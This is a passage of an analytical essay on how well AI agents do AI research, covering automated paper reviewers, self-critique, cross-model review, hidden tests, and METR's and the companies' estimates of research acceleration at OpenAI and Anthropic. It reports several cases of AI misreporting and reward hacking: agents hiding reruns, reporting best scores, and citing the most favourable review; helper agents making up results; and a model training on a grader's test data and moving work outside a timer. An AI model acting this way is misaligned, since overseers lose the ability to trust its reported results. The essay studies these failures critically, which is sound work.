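Yamada and colleagues compared these decisions with real ones from ICLR. The fairest comparison uses papers from 2025, which appeared after the model's training data ended. For human reviewers, they used a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees judged the same papers.

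| Reviewer | Accepted papers it also accepts | Rejected papers it also rejects | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer | 83% | 48% | 66% |
| Second human committee | 48% | 83% | 66% |

The averages match, and Yamada and colleagues conclude that the automated reviewer performs on a par with people. But it makes the opposite errors from human reviewers. It accepts more than half of the papers they rejected, which is the more harmful mistake when most of the work is bad.

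If an agent wrote 100 papers, of which 10 deserved acceptance, the automated reviewer would pass about 8 good papers and 47 bad ones at these rates, so 15% of what it passed would be good. The human committee would pass about 5 good papers and 15 bad ones, or 24% good. Neither separates good papers from bad ones well. Both rates also come from papers written by people, and the reviewer might do better or worse on papers by agents, whose flaws can be different.

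The reviewer's strictness has also varied. *The AI Scientist* (2024), the paper on the first version of the system, reports about the same average accuracy, 65%, on 500 earlier ICLR papers. But in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), that version's reviewer rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including at least four that human reviewers had accepted. Ten papers is a small sample, but anyone using such a reviewer as a filter would have to measure its strictness again after every change.

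Sakana AI also submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put its average above the acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it if Sakana AI hadn't withdrawn it, as agreed beforehand.

This was the first time a paper written entirely by AI had passed such a review, but the acceptance is weaker evidence than it seems. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At that rate, about two of three average submissions would be accepted. Even if each of three papers had only a 30% chance, at least one would be accepted about two times in three.

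People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, so the three papers don't represent what the system usually produces. The team reviewed the papers itself and judged that one met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's. The workshop was looking for interesting negative results, and the successful paper reported one. The system used models from 2025 or earlier, so a current version might do considerably better.

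### Whether models can find flaws in their own work

In *Into the Unknown*, whenever an agent stopped, the system restarted it and told it to assess its own work, up to five times, unless it judged the paper complete. Still, in 58 of the 64 attempts that people examined, the agent accepted limited checks as proof that it had met the requirements, or accepted results despite evidence against them. More time didn't seem to help, since an agent's longer attempts passed no more of the criteria than its shorter ones.

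Models sometimes find faults in other people's claims but miss faults in their own. *Position* (2026) describes agents looking for a way to tell particles apart in physics data. The researchers gave one agent a false claim, which it tested and rejected. The same agent then defended its choice of measurement with three statements that its own tables contradicted. Four of the 15 agents in the main test defended a measurement with physics that didn't fit their data. The test was small and in another field, but it suggests that an agent can report evidence truthfully and still fail to apply it to its own explanation.

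A separate critic should help with this, because it has no explanation of its own to defend. The two agents in the Princeton-led study *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* had one, a second copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and a review form. It never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the same faults as the papers' human graders. For example, both the critic and one expert pointed out that an agent had hand-picked the personality traits it studied. The critic also called one paper's contribution "off-the-shelf", noticing a lack of novelty that the agent hadn't dealt with.

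The critic was still too lenient, since it mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. It was also given no good papers, so *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* can't show whether it could recognise one or would have rejected every paper.

The agents' handling of the reviews was a bigger problem. The critic's most serious objections were mixed with many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents could also consult outside reviewing tools, one of which recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave that review too much weight and cited it in their final reports, although the other reviews were much less favourable. Relying on the most favourable of several reviews inflates a paper's apparent quality, just as reporting the best of several runs inflates a score.

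These agents were otherwise honest. They dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them and reported negative results. In five cases, a helper agent made up or misreported a result, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught all five. In the repeat of one project, GPT-5.6 Sol recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported that they had failed, but in InnovationEval it hid its reruns.

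A likely reason is that InnovationEval gave Sol a number to beat and the other project didn't. If so, misreporting would be worst when agents are trying to improve a fixed score, which is the kind of work they otherwise do best. But the two tasks differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested this directly.

### When a second model helps

A different model could also act as the critic, and it may miss different errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested this by planting errors in material such as code and documents. One review by the same model and one by a different model together caught 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the same model. The mixed pair caught more because only 41% of the faults found by either kind of review were found by both.

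The second model has to be strong, though. A small, cheap model did worse as a reviewer than the original model did reviewing its own work in the same session. Two reviews by a strong outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so much of the benefit may come from the reviewer's quality.

Planted errors may be easier to find than a mistaken assumption that runs through a whole project. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested models on the second kind of error. Ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half correct and half based on a false assumption. The four Claude models, Kimi K3 and two GLM models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong versions. The three OpenAI models were stricter but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones.

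The test also paired each wrong version with a correct answer to the same request by the same model. Reviewers accepted the correct answer and rejected the wrong version in only 4% to 19% of pairs, so the models differed mainly in how readily they approved anything. The reviewers were judging code, and they might have done better with more information about the project. But research plans are usually harder to judge than code, and only one model did clearly better than chance on TASTE, which used research plans.

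### Hidden tests, repeated runs and the cost of checking

A score that the agent can't see is a more reliable check than another opinion. When Weco AI selected versions of its research agent by a hidden score, the rate of reward hacking fell by almost half. But the score has to stay hidden. In Anthropic's forecasting task, Mythos Preview found the data that the grader used for testing and trained on it. In a speed test, the model moved the work to a part of the program outside the timer. Anthropic's checks flagged both tricks. The company excluded those attempts, and people verified the top scores by hand.

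Automated checks take much less time than the research. The agents in *Into the Unknown* took 1,943 hours to write their papers, or about 14 hours per paper, while the automated judge took about 28 minutes per paper. Expert checking is much slower. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* covered only two papers, partly because its authors needed days to grade the agents.

Repeating runs needs no expert, but it can use a lot of computing. To detect a real gain four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the number of runs needed for each method is roughly

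runs of each method = 16 × (typical variation between runs / size of the gain)²

Suppose that runs vary by one point and take 24 GPU-hours each, as in Hübotter and colleagues' tests of SDPO. Checking a gain as large as SDPO's 3.6 points takes only two runs of each method, or 96 GPU-hours. Checking a one-point gain takes 16 runs of each, or 768 GPU-hours, which is about a quarter of the budget in InnovationEval. Checking a half-point gain takes more than the whole budget.

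An agent can limit the number of repeated runs by trying each idea once and repeating only the best few. It must then leave the first scores out of the final comparison, because picking the best of them favours lucky runs. Sol and Fable 5 had already done much of the repetition this requires, but they reported their best scores. The averages from the same runs would have shown how little their methods had achieved.

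## What AI companies see when models join their research

The agents in these tests worked mostly alone, on problems that outsiders could afford to set. At the leading AI companies, researchers work with agents every day on much larger models and can correct the agents along the way. The companies' own records are the most direct evidence of whether models help decide how to build better models, but outsiders can check very little of that evidence.

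### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. A system can meet this definition without proposing any ideas. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

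Until June, the agents ran for fewer hours in total than OpenAI's research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of model output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth by usage were using more than $7,000.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures running time, about 25 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, not three days' worth of human work. The figure can overstate the work done, because if a researcher sets three agents on the same bug and throws away two of the answers, all three agents' hours count. It can also understate the work, since an agent may write in ten minutes what would take a person a day.

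OpenAI also used a classifier to sort the agents' output into the six phases of Epoch AI's task list. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share.

The growth in technical help from agents seems to have changed how people work. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Working out why an experiment crashed involves choosing what to try next, so agents are already making many small research decisions of the kind that a quick test can settle.

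Agents still needed help with longer tasks. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure covers only successes, so it doesn't show how often agents finish such tasks without help. If agents succeeded at 60 of 100 tasks and people stepped in on 33 of those, agents would have finished only 27 of the 100 on their own. OpenAI also left out tasks with unclear outcomes, which probably include a disproportionate share of the tasks that depend on research judgement.

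The count doesn't distinguish between kinds of help either. It goes up by one whether a researcher supplies a missing file path or tells the agent to abandon its whole approach.

### Why a small share of planning text proves little

Models may have more influence over what OpenAI's researchers do than the company's figures suggest, because planning takes up very little text compared with the work that results. A 300-token message recommending harder training questions might lead an agent to produce 600,000 tokens of code and commentary. Planning would then be 0.05% of the output, even if the message determined everything that followed.

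The sorting may also miss some of the planning. OpenAI's data covers coding agents, but a researcher might plan future work in an ordinary chat window or with a colleague. An agent that reads a failed run and decides what to try next is also making a research decision, but its text could easily be sorted into analysis or monitoring.

A large share wouldn't prove much either, because a model can write long plans that nobody follows. A more useful measure would trace each change that made it into a finished model back to whoever suggested it. It would also need to count the suggestions that researchers tried and dropped, since a model that proposes a thousand ideas will sometimes be right. OpenAI hasn't published anything like this.

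### Anthropic on goals and productivity

Anthropic is more explicit about what its models lack. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement when choosing goals. It illustrates this with the stages of a career. A new employee fixes a broken button that someone else found, a more experienced one is told that the network is slow and works out how to investigate, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude now does much of the first two kinds of work. One employee said that humans have the ideas and models implement and test them about ten times faster than before.

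The main evidence that this judgement is improving comes from the next-step test, in which newer models more often suggest a better step than the detour the researchers took. Anthropic also reports a 76% success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, a Claude model judged whether the attempts succeeded, and a person had already chosen the goal in most of these tasks.

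Anthropic's productivity figures are harder to interpret. In March 2026, the company polled 130 research employees, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes what the claim would mean if taken literally. On one reading, having AI would help Anthropic as much as having all its technical staff work four times as fast without it, including in meetings and when thinking. The post calls this very unlikely.

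Part of the gap may come from code of little value. In a July note, METR (2026) lists reasons why a company's code might grow much faster than its research. Models may write longer code than people do for the same purpose. They may also be writing low-stakes code that nobody would have bothered to write before, which is worth perhaps 5% to 20% as much as normal code. And researchers may be producing code because it's fun.

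The note also distinguishes a researcher's speed from the speed of research as a whole, which depends on computing as well as labour. Its author guesses that researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall speed. If that's roughly right, the staff's fourfold estimate is too high, because Anthropic put its overall gain "well short of" twofold at the time.

METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, which cited the survey. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty people have in estimating such things. It also objected that the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before it could do all of the research itself.

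### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

The most thorough outside look at these questions is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR made its estimate. A team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that they saw employee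 surveys but did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

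METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised if the real multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The estimate depends a good deal on the analysis. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative methods, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, and 1.4 would then understate its progress.

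Scores can rise faster for reasons other than AI doing research. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks other non-AI factors probably contributed in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If research had doubled in speed, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast.

Reasoning models are another possible explanation. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of AI capability had sped up since 2023, and that the pattern fitted best when reasoning models had their own, faster trend. But reasoning models arrived during METR's comparison period, so they should have raised the earlier rate too and can't easily explain a further doubling after October 2025.

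According to Bot Mutiny, METR reports that AI working entirely on its own can't yet produce major advances in the parts of model training that matter most, though some researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting that this could soon change. This is the only finding about who supplies the ideas in the public version of the assessment. It doesn't show how often a model suggests something that a person then develops, which is a likely way for useful proposals to enter the research. METR gives no public breakdown by stage of training.

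If both findings are right, Anthropic's research has sped up a lot, mostly because of AI, even though AI has contributed little of major importance on its own. So most of the gain so far probably comes from models carrying out and checking people's ideas.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

The size of the acceleration also matters to Anthropic because its safety policy includes a threshold for it. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met when two conditions hold. First, the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it is plausible that the difference comes from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

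In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in this judgement, partly because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a speedup above two times plausible. Using numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

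METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The model's system card includes METR's view that it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR formed that view on 23 September, before it had finished its longer assessment, and refers readers to that assessment for its broader understanding.

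An earlier METR evaluation suggests what such a model may lack. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model did very well on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, including some that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger Autonomy Threat Model 2, the part of its policy that covers automated research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts most of the system card's other risk judgements but objects strongly to this one. He points out that a few days earlier METR had estimated the acceleration at about 1.9 times, and possibly as high as 3.

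Anthropic has a reasonable case. An estimate that could be 1.3 doesn't establish a doubling, and if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone falls short of one. The policy also compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, while METR compared it with the average over nineteen months. If progress was faster than average for part of that time, the policy's ratio would be lower than METR's.

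The choice of comparison period can also favour Mowshowitz's view. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, during METR's comparison period, so AI may already have been speeding up research for part of it. The acceleration would be larger if measured against a period without that help. The policy also counts progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed. Cotra notes that Anthropic wrote in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and she concludes from METR's public report that Anthropic already has. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

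METR doubts that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate research, but that does little to show that Anthropic is below the threshold, which concerns speed. A model that can't run a research programme by itself might still double the pace of the people who do. The threshold is also meant to give early warning, so a central estimate this close to it is a good reason to act as though the company has crossed it.

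The same system card contains a less disputed point about the model's judgement. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic describes trials in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on biology problems. The model often cited only loosely relevant research and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. These trials are only indirect evidence about AI research, but the agents in InnovationEval similarly overstated the novelty of their training methods.

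### Whether weak judgement holds research back

Anthropic argues that if models carry out research well but choose badly what to work on, that weakness may matter less than people think. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never becomes good at choosing what to work on, people could set the direction, which is a small fraction of the work, and leave the rest to models. Each researcher would then direct far more work than before.

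Anthropic adds that models' research judgement may not stay weak, since models also once failed to explain why a joke was funny and later learned to.

The usual reply is that when some steps get faster, the others set the pace. OpenAI makes this point about its own figures. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks, and it names computing as another limit. A simple formula shows how much this could matter. If a share *h* of the original time can't be shortened and everything else becomes *k* times as fast, then

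overall speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *k*)

| Share of time that stays the same | Everything else 10 times as fast | Everything else instant |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |

Anthropic's argument relies on something like the top row, since the company describes setting direction as a single-digit percentage of the work. But the fixed share also includes waiting for experiments to run. If half of a project's time goes on training runs that agents can't shorten, instant coding would at most double the project's speed.

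The current figures don't distinguish between these cases. A company has an overall speed-up of 1.8 if 5% of its time is fixed and everything else goes 1.9 times as fast, or if half its time is fixed and everything else goes ten times as fast. If better agents then doubled the speed of everything else, the overall speed-up would rise to 3.3 in the first case but only 1.9 in the second.

The formula treats research as a single sequence of steps, so it overstates how much time people lose to waiting. A researcher waiting for one result can start another project. Limited computing power is harder to get around, because parallel projects compete for the same chips.

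There is some evidence of that competition at OpenAI. In August, the company restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, Astra-class models used 59% less computing the following week, and work on other models took up about 85% of the computing this freed. Researchers apparently had other experiments waiting, although some may have been less valuable and run only because chips were available. Weak judgement is a bigger handicap when there aren't enough chips to run every experiment.

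METR, by contrast, found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis, so outsiders can't tell whether METR looked for bottlenecks in choosing ideas, in computing or in both. Still, if AI has produced most of a doubling without making major contributions of its own, Anthropic's argument has held up so far.

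The next year or two should provide a better test. If models keep improving faster while people still choose nearly all the directions, that would support Anthropic's view. If agents' running time and the number of experiments keep rising while progress levels off, the reply would look right, and it would help to know whether researchers were waiting for chips or for good ideas. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but its available computing power had also grown, so the record doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

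A company could test the value of models' judgement more directly by giving two groups of teams the same agents and the same computing power. In one group, the agents would propose and choose experiments as well as run them, while in the other they would only run experiments that people had chosen. After several months, the company could compare the improvements from each group that still worked at full scale. No company has published such an experiment.

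### Who benefits, and what outsiders can check

The companies sell the tools whose usefulness they report. OpenAI repeated its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in a commercial post about customers spending more as they find more value in its products. Tom's Hardware points out that the figures in *When AI builds itself* are self-reported and unaudited, and that they appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public.

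A company doesn't always benefit from reporting a larger speed-up from AI. A large speed-up impresses customers and investors, but one above a safety threshold can bring new obligations. Anthropic's chief executive has also called for the industry to slow down, and the case for slowing down is stronger if AI is accelerating research. Knowing that a company has an interest therefore isn't enough to tell whether its estimate is likely to be too high or too low.

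METR also has interests at stake, because it depends on companies for access and acknowledges that criticising redactions could reduce that access. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | OpenAI's internal logs | Almost nothing |
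| Human help in over half of successful longer tasks | OpenAI's automated classifier | Almost nothing |
| Fourfold output with Mythos Preview | Estimates by Anthropic staff | Almost nothing |
| Progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR's analysis, reported by Bot Mutiny | Scores of released models only |
| About 80% of the acceleration due to AI | METR's judgement, reported by Bot Mutiny | The public part of the reasoning |

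The fourth figure is limited because the case for a lasting acceleration depends on scores from models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz notes that from public models alone, one could argue that capabilities jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise followed their earlier trend.

Outsiders can measure some of this too. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster, and randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's final performance after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot doesn't show how either model compares with working without AI. It also doesn't test whether a model can choose a research goal, because METR had already chosen it.

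Measurements of the companies themselves still depend on what they agree to share, which CSET describes as patchy and voluntary. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a first snapshot of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. Anthropic also says it plans to give several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. Such a figure would reveal little about models' ideas if it measured a share of all work, because the few decisions that set a project's direction would barely affect it. OpenAI's token counts have the same weakness.
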